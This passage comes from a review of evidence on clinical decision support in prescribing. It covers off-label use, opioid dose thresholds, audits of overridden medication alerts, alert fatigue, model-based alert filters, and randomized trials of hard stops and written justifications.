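Unlike Persell's panel, nobody in these studies reviewed individual reasons, so the British figures cannot show what share were justified. They do show that recorded reasons are somewhat less trustworthy when there is a reward for giving them. Letting clinicians switch off an alert by typing a reason also creates a small reward, even without payment. But removing that option has its own dangers. Doran and colleagues point to a Californian payment scheme under which some practices forced noncompliant patients off their lists.

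### Off-label and off-guideline

Software that treats every off-label prescription as a deviation from guidelines, and every on-label one as compliant, will misjudge some prescriptions, because drug labels and guidelines can disagree in either direction. American doctors who prescribe amitriptyline for nerve pain do so off-label, because the drug is approved for depression, yet several guidelines recommend it for nerve pain. Conversely, a sleeping pill may be approved for insomnia while guidelines for older adults advise against it.

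The best-known outcome evidence comes from *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale and colleagues, 2016). The researchers followed 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions in a network of primary care practices in Quebec. Most prescriptions do not state what the drug is for, but the network's electronic record required doctors to enter a reason for each one. About 12 percent of the prescriptions were off-label, and four-fifths of those lacked strong scientific evidence.

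| | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted risk compared with on-label use |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | |
| Off-label, strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |
| Off-label, without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. Off-label use backed by strong evidence was about as safe as on-label use, although the group was small enough that a moderate increase in risk remains possible. Off-label use backed by weak evidence was riskier than on-label use. A warning on every off-label prescription would therefore fail to distinguish between two quite different risks.

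This was an observational study, and doctors may turn to poorly supported uses when a patient is sicker or the standard drugs have already failed. The researchers adjusted for many such differences but could not remove them all. They also counted only harms, and a patient with no approved option left might reasonably accept a higher risk of side effects for a chance of relief. The result supports asking about the evidence for an unusual prescription but would not justify blocking it.

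### The opioid thresholds

American opioid prescribing shows what can happen when institutions turn another agency's guideline into rules and leave out its exceptions. In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It expressed doses in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), a scale for comparing different opioids. Doctors were to reassess the benefits and risks carefully before raising a dose to 50 MME a day or more, and to either avoid raising it to 90 or more or justify the decision carefully.

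Doctors could thus exceed the 90 MME threshold if they justified the decision. The threshold also concerned dose increases, and the guideline contained no instruction to lower the dose of everyone already taking more. It did not apply to cancer treatment, palliative care or end-of-life care.

Caution was reasonable because the risk of overdose rises with the dose, and doctors had overprescribed heavily during years when their individual judgment was trusted. A legislator could reasonably doubt that asking the same doctors to justify their decisions would be enough. Some states, insurers and pharmacies adopted fixed limits on dose or duration, and some doctors reduced or stopped the drugs of patients who had taken high doses for years.

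Medicare, the US insurance program for older and disabled people, adopted more flexible rules in 2019. Its drug plans had to flag prescriptions that brought a patient to 90 MME a day, and the pharmacist could resolve the alert by consulting the prescriber. Plans could add a hard stop at 200 MME or above. Patients in hospice care or with cancer pain were exempt. Patients without an exemption still depended on a pharmacist and a doctor reaching each other in time.

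That same year Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, who wrote the CDC guideline, published *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing*. They objected to policies that cited the guideline to support hard limits and abrupt reductions, because it had recommended neither.

Several studies then linked opioid dose reductions to harm. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (Agnoli et al., 2021) followed 113,618 American patients who had taken a stable dose of at least 50 MME for a year. After a reduction, patients had 9.3 emergency or hospital visits for overdose or withdrawal per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 without a reduction. The rates of mental health crises were 7.6 and 3.3. A study of nearly 1.4 million US veterans (Oliva et al., 2020) found that those who stopped opioids had a higher risk of death from overdose or suicide, and that the increase was larger for patients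 who had taken the drugs longer.

These comparisons have the same weakness as the study of people who stopped statins. Doctors may cut the dose because a patient has run out of pills early, seems depressed or has already had an overdose. Such a patient is in more danger whether or not the dose is cut. The comparisons could also err in the opposite direction if doctors avoid cutting the dose for the most fragile patients.

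Larochelle and colleagues (2022) tried to limit the problem by excluding patients with signs of opioid misuse and analyzing the data as if they came from a trial. Over 11 months, about 1.10 percent of patients whose doses came down gradually had an overdose or a suicide event, compared with 0.96 percent of those on a stable dose. The difference is much smaller than the earlier studies suggested, but there is no sign that reducing the dose made these patients safer. None of the three studies looked separately at reductions that a fixed limit forced on a doctor, so they cannot show how much harm the limits did.

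In its 2022 revision of the guideline, the CDC removed the dose thresholds from the recommendations and advised against stopping opioids abruptly unless there are signs of a life-threatening problem. It also said that the recommendations are voluntary and warned against applying them as inflexible standards. The supporting text still gives 50 MME as a dose beyond which many patients gain little extra relief while the risks keep rising. A program that searches the document for numbers could find that figure and treat it as a limit again.

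## Audits of overridden medication alerts

Doctors at two hospitals in Riyadh overrode 4.2 million medication alerts in 31 months, or 95 percent of those the software produced, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022). Medication alerts warn about problems such as drug interactions, allergies, high doses and poor kidney function. The rules behind them usually come from drug databases rather than guidelines, but an override raises the same question as any other deviation, which is whether the doctor had a good reason. Persell's panel in Chicago could read the doctor's reason, but researchers who audit medication alerts often have only a record of the mouse click and the patient's chart.

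### What an override rate measures

The override rate, the share of alerts that prescribers override, is easy to calculate from software logs. A high rate can mean that prescribers are ignoring good warnings or that the warnings are bad. The rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and it is also a poor record of what prescribers decided.

Many overrides only postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which clinicians overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient", so some of these clinicians may have followed the advice later.

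The override rate also depends on when the alert appears. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers on three heart wards in London. During ward rounds, doctors overrode 14 of 15 reminders to assess a patient's risk of blood clots, compared with 6 of 19 at other times. Junior doctors typed in the orders while the team moved from bed to bed, and usually left the clot assessment for the afternoon.

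Logged acceptances can also mislead. In a Seoul emergency department, the software logged an alert as accepted if the doctor withdrew the order. Park, Chae and colleagues read the charts for *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* (2022) and found that many doctors had placed the same order again within 48 hours. At least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as accepted were really overrides.

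To find out whether overrides are justified, researchers usually ask pharmacists or physicians to judge a sample of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides. Average override rates ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 percent, and reviewers judged 29.4 to 100 percent of overrides appropriate. The ranges for single alert types are hardly narrower.

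| Alert type | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risk in older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

These figures are approximate. For example, the review's range for kidney alerts starts at 27 percent, although its own table includes an audit that found 12 percent. Even so, the range for interaction alerts, 0 to 95 percent, is so wide that designers have no typical figure to rely on.

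### Two audits of the same clinics

Two audits from Boston show how such different results arise. Overlapping teams of researchers carried out both in the same 36 primary care practices from 2009 to 2011. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined alerts about drug interactions. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined alerts about drugs that can harm patients with weak kidneys.

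| | Interaction alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 24,849 | 4,120 |
| Override rate | 60.2% | 78.2% |
| Overrides reviewed | 496 | 289 |
| Prescribers sampled | The 62 with the highest override rates | 25 frequent overriders and 10 others |
| Main basis for judgment | The pair of drugs | The patient's chart and recent kidney function |
| Judged appropriate | 68.2% | 29.4% |

Differences between the alerts explain part of the gap. An interaction alert appears whenever a patient's drugs include a listed pair, and many of these pairs are acceptable at a low dose or with monitoring. A kidney alert already uses the patient's own blood test, so clinicians have fewer good reasons to disagree with it. Cho and colleagues suggest that the relatively clear rules for kidney disease explain their lower figure. Most of the overrides they accepted involved a temporary dip in kidney function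 or a value close to the threshold. Allergy alerts are at the other extreme. In a study of more than 150,000 of them in a single health system, Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) reported that reviewers accepted over 96 percent of the overrides.

Differences in sampling do not readily explain why Slight and colleagues reported the higher of the two figures. They reviewed only the most frequent overriders, who might be more careless than their colleagues, but that would have lowered their figure. Cho and colleagues checked for this effect directly and found that reviewers accepted 28.4 percent of overrides by frequent overriders and 31.6 percent of those by the others. However, every prescriber in their sample had received more than 20 kidney alerts. The 544 prescribers who had received fewer, 93 percent of the total, overrode them less often, and nobody reviewed their decisions.

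The reviewers' criteria matter much more. For interaction alerts, the panel mostly judged the combination of drugs. It rejected overrides for pairs that can cause serious harm, such as sildenafil with nitroglycerin, which can make blood pressure collapse, and accepted most others. The researchers then read the charts of the 338 accepted cases and found that prescribers had done what they said they would in 214. Prescribers kept only 43 of their 121 promises to monitor the patient. If an override counts as appropriate only when the prescriber followed through, the share of appropriate overrides falls from 68 to 43 percent, which closes more than half of the gap with the kidney audit.

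Criteria also change. Cho and colleagues' reviewers used a threshold of 50 mL a minute for metformin, which was involved in almost half of the kidney overrides that the study analyzed by drug. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed its warning on metformin for people with moderately reduced kidney function, so a panel today might accept some overrides that the reviewers rejected.

### When better scores mean worse alerts

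Other audits in Boston hospitals and clinics gave still more varied results for kidney alerts. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) covers three years of alerts at a large teaching hospital. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) covers intensive care. Poly and colleagues list two more audits by the same groups.

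| Kidney alerts | Years | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients (Nanji and colleagues) | 2009–2012 | 2.2% |
| Outpatients (a separate audit led by Nanji) | 2009–2011 | 12% |
| Intensive care (Wong and colleagues) | 2009–2011 | 27% |
| Outpatients (Cho and colleagues) | 2009–2011 | 29.4% |
| Intensive care (a later study led by Wong) | 2016–2017 | 87.5% |

The two outpatient audits cover the same years and report almost the same override rate, 78 percent, so they probably drew on the same set of alerts. The difference between 12 and 29 percent therefore likely comes from the choice of cases and the reviewers' standards.

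The jump in intensive care has another cause. Doctors' overrides looked much better in the second study mainly because the alerts had become worse. In 2015 the hospital replaced its home-grown software, which staff had tuned for years, with a commercial system. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in the second study concerned minerals such as potassium and magnesium, which doctors in intensive care often need to replace. The old software had not raised these alerts, which the researchers considered clinically insignificant.

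In the Seoul study, Park and colleagues judged the alerts and the doctors' responses separately. Only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3 percent) were relevant to the patient, but 92.4 percent of the responses were appropriate. A doctor who overrode every alert unread would have scored about 93 percent, so a high share of appropriate overrides is not evidence that doctors weigh the warnings. The study covered only 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the department's other alerts may be relevant more often. The reviewers agreed only moderately on whether an alert was relevant, and less on whether the response was appropriate.

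In Riyadh, by contrast, reviewers approved of 80 percent of the alerts, but they asked only whether each alert had followed its own rule. An alert can meet that standard even when the doctor is right to override it. They also accepted 79 percent of the overrides. They were most critical of allergy overrides, which reviewers in Boston had almost always accepted. For one type of allergy alert, they accepted only 16 of 37 overrides.

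### Overrides and harm

A reviewer's judgment that an override was inappropriate is only an opinion unless it also predicts what happens to patients. Nanji and colleagues judged the overrides in their hospital study but did not measure harm. Wong and colleagues measured it in a 2017 study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts by looking for adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a drug. Most overrides were appropriate and harmless. They found seven adverse drug events in their sample, and these were more likely after inappropriate overrides.

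Their later study followed patients in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Two pharmacists judged 81.6 percent of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know those verdicts, looked for injuries among patients who had received the drug. They found 16.5 definite or possible adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The sixfold difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness. Reviewers can evidently identify the more dangerous overrides from charts.

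The sixfold figure is weaker evidence of actual injury than it appears. Only four of the 56 events were definite. At least 36 were changes in the heart's electrical activity that raise the risk of a dangerous rhythm, though many patients with such changes never develop one. One patient died after a cardiac arrest that may have been related to an overridden warning about such a change, but that patient's heart tracing had already been abnormal on admission.

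The two rates and the total also imply that about three-quarters of the events followed overrides that the pharmacists had accepted, because those were much more common. A justified override can still carry a risk that calls for monitoring, and doctors at the Boston clinics often didn't do the monitoring they had promised. The researchers proposed that a doctor who selects "will monitor" for a drug like digoxin should also get an order for the blood test.

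Some alerts do little to separate dangerous orders from safe ones. *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*, another intensive care study by Wong's team, examined overrides of warnings that a dose exceeded the usual maximum. Almost 90 percent of the overrides were appropriate, and insulin was the drug most often involved. Patients' insulin needs vary so widely that a fixed maximum is a poor guide to whether a dose is safe.

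Audits of overrides also miss the harm that alerts can cause. In the London study, the clot reminder appeared with every medicine, and a doctor could not prescribe anything until someone had filled in the form or clicked an override button. One doctor entered a batch of drugs, forgot to click the button for one of them, and later learned that a patient's potassium had never been prescribed. In Seoul, doctors wrongly followed eight irrelevant alerts out of 382. A study that sampled only overrides would not have found these eight cases.

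### How strong is the evidence for alert fatigue?

The usual explanation of alert fatigue is that prescribers learn it from experience. If nearly every alert is irrelevant, reading them rarely helps, so prescribers start to close them all without reading them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes this as a shift from analytical thinking to mental shortcuts. A doctor in the London study admitted to "clicking without sometimes looking" after prescribing many drugs.

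High override rates are weak evidence of alert fatigue, because ignoring a bad alert is the correct response. Researchers would have to show that prescribers respond worse to the same good alert when they also receive more bad ones. The Seoul doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, which is consistent with fatigue, but the sample was small and the study had no comparison group of doctors who saw fewer alerts.

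Counting overridden alerts can also make repeated decisions look like declining attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examines warnings that a patient's genes may make certain painkillers riskier. It found that clinicians were more likely to override each additional alert. However, the software repeated the warning at refills, so the increase could come from clinicians who knew that the patient tolerated the drug and had to make the same decision again.

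Cho and colleagues suspected that fatigue contributed to the high override rate in the Boston clinics. But the 1,718 prescribers received 197,288 medication alerts of all kinds in three years, an average of about 38 each per year. Although some received far more, an average of less than one a week makes it hard to blame the number of alerts. More than two-thirds of the prescribers who frequently overrode kidney alerts also frequently overrode other types, which could reflect fatigue or a lasting habit of trusting their own judgment over the computer's.

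Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) complained about badly timed and irrelevant alerts, as well as too many alerts. For instance, a doctor who opens a chart for some other purpose is likely to dismiss an alert quickly. Some clinicians reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

Irrelevant alerts are common, and clinicians say they click through them. It is less certain how many useful warnings they miss as a result. A trial could settle this by removing irrelevant alerts for a random half of prescribers and comparing how the two groups respond to the remaining alerts.

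### Comments that expose faulty alerts

Some systems let prescribers type a comment when they override an alert. In Riyadh, doctors did so for fewer than 1 in 200 overrides, and 68 percent of their comments were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". The drop-down menu was not much more informative, because doctors chose either "physician approved override" or "no overridden reason selected" in 81 percent of overrides.

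At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student reviewing overrides noticed that some doctors had left angry comments and that some of their complaints were valid. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Cranky comments*. They took the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments each, read a sample of the comments and checked the complaints against patients' records. They classified 62 rules as broken, meaning that the alert had appeared at least once when its own logic should have prevented it. Another 13 worked as written but did not account for important information in the chart. Together, these 75 rules were more than a quarter of the system's active rules.

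Three cases show what can go wrong:

- One alert warned about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the repair, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.
- Another recommended a beta-blocker for patients who were already taking one. The drug, carvedilol, belonged to a category that the rule did not include. One doctor's comment was "you are stupid".
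- A third asked for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. Some of these patients were only using cyclosporine eye drops, which do not require the tests.

An auditor who looked only at the logs would have thought the doctors in the carvedilol case were refusing a recommended treatment. Kmetik's team had found the same kind of error in quality measures.

The researchers also tested ways to find the faulty rules faster. They ranked the rules by how many of their comments contained words or punctuation that suggested annoyance. Of the top 20, 16 were faulty, a modest improvement over the 12 or 13 expected from a random choice. A simple statistical classifier trained on labeled comments found 17, and ranking rules by how often people commented found only 8. The hospital group decided that its staff could simply read every comment, and they now receive a daily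 email with the annoyed ones highlighted.

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that some prescribers used their reason for overriding to pass the matter on to someone else, although other users often cannot see these reasons. Prescribers may not realize that a note asking a colleague to check a blood level may never reach that colleague.

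Language models can do some of the reading. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's summaries of a year of alert comments at Vanderbilt University Medical Center could help staff improve the alerts. In a related project at Vanderbilt, a machine learning method whose reasoning people can inspect flagged alerts that staff dismissed because of problems elsewhere, such as gaps in training or staffing, according to VUMC News' *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024). In this kind of work, people still decide whether to change a rule, and they lose only the time it takes to reject a bad suggestion.

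### Models as alert filters

A more ambitious use is to let a model decide which alerts a doctor sees for each patient. One way to do this is to train the model on doctors' past responses and hide the alerts they would probably override. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that this can perpetuate poor decisions, and the kidney audit shows how serious the harm could be.

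If the software produced 1,000 kidney alerts and doctors behaved as they did in the study by Cho and colleagues, they would override 782 of them, about 230 justifiably and 552 mistakenly. A filter that predicted overrides perfectly would hide all 782. The override rate would drop to zero, which would look like a success. Doctors would be spared 230 needless alerts, but 552 errors would go through without a warning. These doctors would have ignored the warnings anyway, so the filter would add no errors at first. But it would remove the chance to prevent the existing ones with a clearer warning or with training for the small group of prescribers who account for many of them.

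The alternative is to filter by facts about the patient. If someone with a recorded penicillin allergy has since taken amoxicillin, a closely related drug, without trouble, an allergy alert for amoxicillin is probably false, however doctors usually respond to it. The 2026 allergy study does this with records of drugs that patients have already received, which it uses to identify the ones they tolerate. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) describes HELIOT, a prototype that also reads free-text descriptions of past reactions. In tests on synthetic patients, HELIOT produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer real problems than conventional rules, but real allergy histories are often vague or contradictory.

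A filter of this kind also has to weigh the same fact differently for each type of alert. "Patient has tolerated this drug in the past" was the most common reason for overriding the kidney alerts in Boston, but reviewers accepted only 58 of the 180 overrides based on it. Years of safe use are good evidence against an allergy, but little evidence that metformin is still safe once a patient's kidneys have started to fail. A model that learned from allergy alerts to accept this reason would be wrong about most of these kidney overrides.

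Evidence from practice is still limited. The 2026 review of alert fatigue found that machine learning filters had proved feasible only in single-site studies. According to the allergy study, research had not yet tested whether language models can use a patient's own data to decide which alerts to hide.

Some designers would go further and let the software correct the record, for example by suggesting that staff downgrade a penicillin allergy after the patient has taken amoxicillin safely. Correcting the record would prevent further false alerts. But if the software made the change itself and was wrong, no doctor who treated the patient afterwards would see the warning.

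## Trials of blocking an order or asking for a reason

An audit of overrides can only describe how doctors reacted to the alerts they got. To learn what blocking an order or asking a question changes, researchers have to randomly assign which clinicians get the block or question. Two trials that began a week apart in August 2006, at the same pair of Philadelphia hospitals, come close to comparing the two directly. The software in one trial blocked orders for a risky pair of drugs, while the software in the other required a response but let the order through.

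### The Philadelphia hard stop

Both trials concerned warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little warfarin lets clots form and too much causes bleeding, so clinicians adjust the dose using the INR, a blood test that measures how slowly blood clots. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, strengthens warfarin's effect. Malone, Horn and colleagues, in *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim*, describe three likely causes: the antibiotic slows the enzyme that breaks warfarin down, pushes warfarin off the blood proteins that bind it, and disturbs the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting. They don't rule out the combination but advise that patients may need more INR tests and a different warfarin dose.

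At the two hospitals, pharmacists already telephoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, and some clinicians went ahead anyway. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania therefore randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, either to these phone calls or to a "nearly hard stop" on screen. The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, explain how a clinician could still get an order through:

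- A doctor ordering warfarin for a patient on the antibiotic could stop the antibiotic, and the software would then accept the warfarin.
- A doctor who wanted the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, could enter that reason in the alert window. Clinicians did this for only seven alerts.
- Anyone else had to call the pharmacy.

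The trial's main measure was whether the clinician ordered the same drug again within ten minutes. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 57.2 percent of the blocks (111 of 194). In the control group, the figure was 13.5 percent of the cases that would have triggered a block (20 of 148).

The block clearly changed what clinicians did at the screen, but these figures are a rough guide to how many patients avoided the combination. A pharmacist's phone call may well come more than ten minutes after the order, so the measure could miss much of the control group's response. It may also have undercounted compliance with the block. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, which includes an interview with Strom, 78 of the 83 reorders in the blocked group were for warfarin. The alert's instructions were to stop the antibiotic before ordering warfarin, so a doctor who followed them and then reordered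 warfarin would seem to count as noncompliant. The block's effect also weakened as clinicians complied steadily less after the first three months, although the two groups still differed at the end.

### Four delayed treatments

Each month, the researchers looked for patients who, because of the alert, had missed a drug they needed. By February 2007 they had found four. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, never got the preventive antibiotic that the reviewers considered appropriate. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. In the four records, Strom and Schinnar found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The university's ethics board still ended the trial about a month early. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it seemed so obvious that the control group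 would be worse off without the alert.

Four cases are enough to show that a block can delay justified orders even when clinicians can override it. The case of the critically ill patient is the most telling because clinicians could release a preventive order by typing a reason, at least if the order was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* infection. Apparently, a designer who had foreseen the exception and provided an override for it still could not rely on a busy doctor to use it.

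The cases are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. The 194 blocks involved only 52 patients. About 8 percent of those patients had a serious delay, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 percent. There is no rate to compare this with, because the researchers counted delays caused by the alert, and the control group had no alert. A pharmacist's call can also lead a doctor to drop a drug that the patient needs.

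The four cases also don't establish that the block did more harm than good. If the blocked clinicians had behaved like the control group, they would have abandoned the order after about 26 of the 194 alerts instead of 111. Some of the 85 additional abandoned orders may have spared a patient a dangerous bleed. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that the balance is unclear, because they would have had to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out how many bled. Nobody judged which of the 111 abandoned orders had been mistakes. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, about 300 of its patients a year were still receiving both drugs after the trial, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. By then the hospitals had returned to phone calls from pharmacists.

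### An alert that only wanted an answer

The other Philadelphia trial tested a gentler measure on nearly the same number of clinicians. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, studied orders that combined warfarin with an NSAID, a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. NSAIDs can irritate the stomach lining and make blood platelets less effective, so they make a patient on warfarin more likely to bleed. Half of the 1,963 clinicians got an alert they had to respond to, and the other half got the ordinary commercial warning, which they could ignore.

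| | Warfarin and antibiotic | Warfarin and NSAID |
|---|---|---|
| New alert | Blocks the order, with exits | Requires a response |
| Comparison | Pharmacist's phone call | Passive warning |
| Did not reorder, new alert | 57.2% (111 of 194) | 25% (114 of 464) |
| Did not reorder, comparison | 13.5% (20 of 148) | 28% (154 of 560) |

Requiring a response made no detectable difference. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the new alert, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16, so a modest benefit and a modest harm are both possible. This result is surprising because a doctor can often replace an NSAID with another painkiller, while the antibiotic may have no good substitute. *Electronic medication alerts reduce inappropriate prescribing of warfarin with interacting drugs* describes a study in 15 primary care clinics where softer alerts did reduce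 such prescribing.

Requiring a reason doesn't ensure that the answer is useful. Veterans Affairs hospitals in the US require prescribers to give a reason when they override a critical drug interaction alert, and pharmacists use that reason to check the order. In *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts*, a study of 291,890 overrides, 53 percent of the responses were "no reason provided". Only 20 percent of the reasons for overriding critical alerts were clinically useful to a pharmacist.

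### Written reasons for antibiotics

Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, asked clinicians for a reason in a way that put them under more social pressure. Their trial covered 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and looked at colds, acute bronchitis and influenza. Guidelines advise against antibiotics for these illnesses because the drugs rarely help.

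The researchers tested three measures over 18 months. "Accountable justification" prompted clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic to write a reason, which appeared in the patient's record for colleagues to read. If a clinician wrote nothing, the record showed that no justification had been given. "Suggested alternatives" displayed other treatments on screen. "Peer comparison" was an email telling clinicians whether they were among the top performers. Each practice received from none to all three measures, and the researchers separated the effects statistically.

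| | Antibiotic rate at start | Rate after 18 months | Extra fall compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Prescribing fell by 18 points with written justification and by 11 points in the control practices, so the prompt accounts for only about 7 points of the fall. All the clinicians had taken a course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions, which may explain much of the fall in the control practices.

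Part of that gain disappeared once the prompts stopped. Over the next 12 months, the rate in the justification group rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent, while the control rate fell from 14 to 12 percent, according to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*. (The follow-up used slightly different estimates of the rates at the end of the trial.) CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that only the peer comparison group still did significantly better than the controls. The prompt probably worked in large part by making antibiotics more awkward to prescribe, since the improvement should have lasted longer if it had mainly taught clinicians which prescriptions were mistakes. That awkwardness can discourage a justified prescription as easily as a mistaken one.

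Asking for a reason may work if colleagues can read the answer, but the antibiotic trial differed from the NSAID trial in many other ways. Its clinicians worked in primary care, had just studied the relevant guidelines, and faced the same decision repeatedly. At the Veterans Affairs hospitals, someone also read the reasons, but most of them were still useless.

### Which prescriptions disappeared?

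Meeker's team could not tell how many justified prescriptions the prompt prevented. They tried to keep most such prescriptions out of the data by excluding patients who had certain other illnesses or another infection that might need treatment, then counted every remaining antibiotic as inappropriate. This is a sensible way to measure overuse, because most antibiotics for a cold are mistakes. But if a doctor coded a visit as bronchitis and prescribed an antibiotic because a frail patient seemed to be developing pneumonia, the prescription would count as inappropriate, however good the written reason. The trial's results do not include an independent review of the reasons doctors wrote.

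Such a measure does not distinguish mistaken prescriptions from justified ones. Suppose a group of clinics writes 100 antibiotic prescriptions that the guideline advises against, of which 90 are mistaken and 10 justified. After the clinics introduce a prompt, 40 remain. These could be 30 mistaken prescriptions and all 10 justified ones, which would be an excellent result. If doctors gave up both kinds at the same rate, 36 mistaken and 4 justified prescriptions would remain. Either way, the reported reduction in inappropriate prescribing would be 60 percent.

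The researchers looked for patients who might have gone without a drug they needed. Among patients sent home without an antibiotic, about 0.4 percent in the control practices came back within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection, compared with about 1.4 percent in practices with both written justification and peer comparison. No other combination of measures had a significantly higher rate than the controls, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, an antibiotic at the original visit might have helped some of the additional patients who came back.

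A smaller pilot of the same three measures, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, reported separate results for sinusitis and sore throats, which sometimes need an antibiotic, and for infections that don't. Prescribing fell only from 50.3 to 44.7 percent in the first group but from 24.7 to 5.2 percent in the second, so clinicians were evidently cutting back selectively. However, the pilot found no significant link between any of the three measures and prescribing in either group, so the course that everyone took beforehand may explain the drop. The groups also depend on the clinician's own diagnosis, and a clinician who wants to prescribe without being challenged can record a heavy cold as sinusitis.

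### Later trials

Stephen Persell, who led the Northwestern study of recorded exceptions, later studied the effect of asking clinicians to justify unnecessary tests in writing. In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) randomized 60 Chicago-area practices with 371 clinicians. All the clinicians received a short course, and half also got alerts about three kinds of overuse. Two alerts asked for a reason, which went into the chart under the heading "Testing Justification". One was for PSA tests, which screen for prostate cancer, in men aged 76 or over, and the other was for urine tests without a specific reason in women aged 65 or over. The third alert only warned about the dangers of treating diabetes too aggressively in patients aged 75 or over.

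After 18 months, the alerts had lowered PSA testing by 8.7 per 100 patients a year relative to the course alone. Testing hardly changed among clinicians who got the alerts, so almost all of this difference came from a rise in the group that took only the course. An error in the randomization had put a disproportionate share of the clinics with high PSA testing rates in the alert group. High rates tend to fall and low ones to rise without any intervention, so the true effect may be smaller.

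Urine tests without a specific reason fell by 5.5 per 100. The researchers counted a test as unnecessary if the record contained no code for a relevant symptom or condition, so a doctor who responded to the alert by adding a code for painful urination would have improved the score while ordering the same test. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate too much testing from too little documentation. Better documentation can help the next doctor who reads the chart, but it doesn't spare the patient an unnecessary test.

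The diabetes result is a rare measurement of overcorrection caused by an alert. Overtreatment fell by only 1.4 per 100 patients. Among patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled, about 1 more per 200 in the alert group had their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over roughly three months, rise above 9 percent. That is high even by the relaxed targets for older people. Emergency care for high blood sugar did not increase. The alert did not ask for a reason, so the trial did not test whether asking for one would have protected those patients.

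HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that the effect on urine tests, but not on PSA tests, lasted a year after the alerts ended. Clinicians might find it easier to keep adding a symptom code than to keep refusing a test that a patient expects, though nobody has tested this explanation.

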